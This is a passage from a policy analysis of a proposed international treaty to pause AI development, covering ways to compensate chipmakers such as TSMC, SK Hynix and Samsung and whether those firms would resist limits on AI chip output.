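Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but none of its articles provides for paying the chip firms. The main reward for a country that joins is permission to keep making and using AI chips under supervision. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk by a MIRI researcher, described peaceful nuclear power as a kind of compensation for countries that gave up nuclear weapons. South Korea would gain less than many of those countries did, because they got access to a nuclear industry they didn't have, while it would get permission to continue making memory chips.

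MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says members would not have to enforce the ban on countries that stayed out, but would have to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to do so. A supplier country that stayed out could therefore face sanctions, which would also hurt the members because they would lose its chips or machines.

### Ways to pay a chip firm

Germany's coal settlement and the ozone fund both paid for losses that could be estimated. Losses on AI chips are harder to estimate, and each way of compensating a firm for them gives it a reason to behave badly.

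Under a purchase guarantee, a state or a group of states promises to buy chips if other customers do not. It might cover the shortfall whenever SK Hynix's HBM sales fell below 80% of the previous year's. SK Hynix could keep its staff and suppliers, and the government would pay nothing if demand held up. But SK Hynix would have less reason to look for other customers. The state could also end up with a stockpile of AI memory, which would make the pause easier to break. Paying for idle factory space instead would avoid the stockpile but would leave the factory ready to restart. The ozone fund dealt with a similar problem in China by making producers retire idle capacity.

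Under loss-sharing, the state pays part of the profit a firm loses because of the pause. Officials must therefore estimate what the firm would have earned without the pause. Samsung, for example, might announce a huge expansion just before the talks, then claim the profits from factories it never meant to build. To prevent this, officials could count only contracts signed before a fixed date. But companies that knew the date was coming would have an incentive to sign contracts for chips they expected a government to forbid.

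Loss-sharing also weakens the incentive to adapt. Suppose the state covers half of SK Hynix's losses and the company makes an extra US$1 billion of profit from ordinary memory. Its compensation falls by US$500 million, so it gains only US$500 million overall. If the state covered 90%, the company would gain only US$100 million and might not make the effort. And when memory prices fell, as they have in every previous cycle, SK Hynix would have a strong incentive to blame the pause for the resulting losses.

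The state could instead use research grants or tax credits to support other uses of chips, such as in cars, medical equipment and factory machines. Residents and suppliers would benefit, as they did from the roads and training that the Dutch state paid for around Eindhoven. But firms could claim money for projects they had already planned, and some of the equipment could later go back to making AI chips. The markets for these other uses are also too small to replace the AI market, so the support would work better alongside a payment than in place of one.

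If a government caps training, the best way to compensate the chip firms seems to be a purchase guarantee limited to chips for running approved models. The firms and their industry sources keep saying demand for such chips will stay strong. If they believe it, the guarantee costs the government little and they have less reason to oppose the cap. If they demand a much larger payment, officials learn that the firms are less confident than they sound. A limit on chip output would also require the government to share the firms' losses, because they could not make the chips it had promised to buy.

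Any generous scheme would soon be too expensive for one supplier country. In the middle case of the TSMC example, covering half the loss would cost Taiwan US$6.3 billion a year. That is most of what TSMC has recently paid in tax, and the tax would shrink as its profits fell. The United States or a common fund would have to contribute. TSMC would then have to trust foreign governments to keep paying for years after it had cut its output, when it would have much less bargaining power.

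### Why they might not fight

There are good reasons to think the firms would accept a pause with little resistance. TSMC can hardly keep up with its orders, and 권 reported that memory makers cannot meet all their demand. A moderate slowdown might only shorten the backlog. It could also keep the firms from building too many factories at the top of a boom, a mistake that has ruined memory makers before.

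An output limit might raise the chipmakers' profits. If together they sold 20% fewer chips and the price rose by 25%, revenue would stay the same (0.8 × 1.25 = 1) and they would spend less on materials and power. Competing companies normally can't agree to restrict output, because competition law forbids it and each would be tempted to cheat, but a treaty would impose the limit on all of them. The firms also depend on Washington and would probably lose a fight over the limit, so accepting a slower but longer boom looks better for them.

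This argument is convincing for a short pause or a mild limit. It also explains why the firms might rather negotiate over quotas than oppose them. But higher prices depend on customers still wanting the chips, and a cap on training would reduce demand. Contracts may prevent Samsung from raising the price of much of its memory, and governments could tax the extra profit, as the United States did with CFCs.

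The firms have also committed to fast growth. TSMC is building about 20 factories worldwide and considering a site in Texas, according to Toyo Keizai. It can't recover its investment if the factories run half empty. Delay costs the firms money even if the sales come eventually. At a discount rate of 10%, a profit of US$10 billion that arrives five years late is worth only US$6.2 billion today. Shareholders who bought at 2026 prices were paying for growth, and many would want managers to defend it.

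The firms' dependence on Washington discourages them from openly resisting a pause only if Washington supports it. The Trump administration opposes one, so for now the firms could resist without risking their supply of American parts, and might even please the White House. If American policy changed, they would still have good reason to argue over quotas, dates and definitions, which would be far less risky than fighting the whole agreement.

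The length of the pause may matter most. A chip firm might tolerate two slow years in the hope of selling more afterwards. But Scher and colleagues envisage a halt that could last decades. By the time it ended, every machine TSMC owns today would be worn out, and the promise of a longer boom would have lost its appeal.
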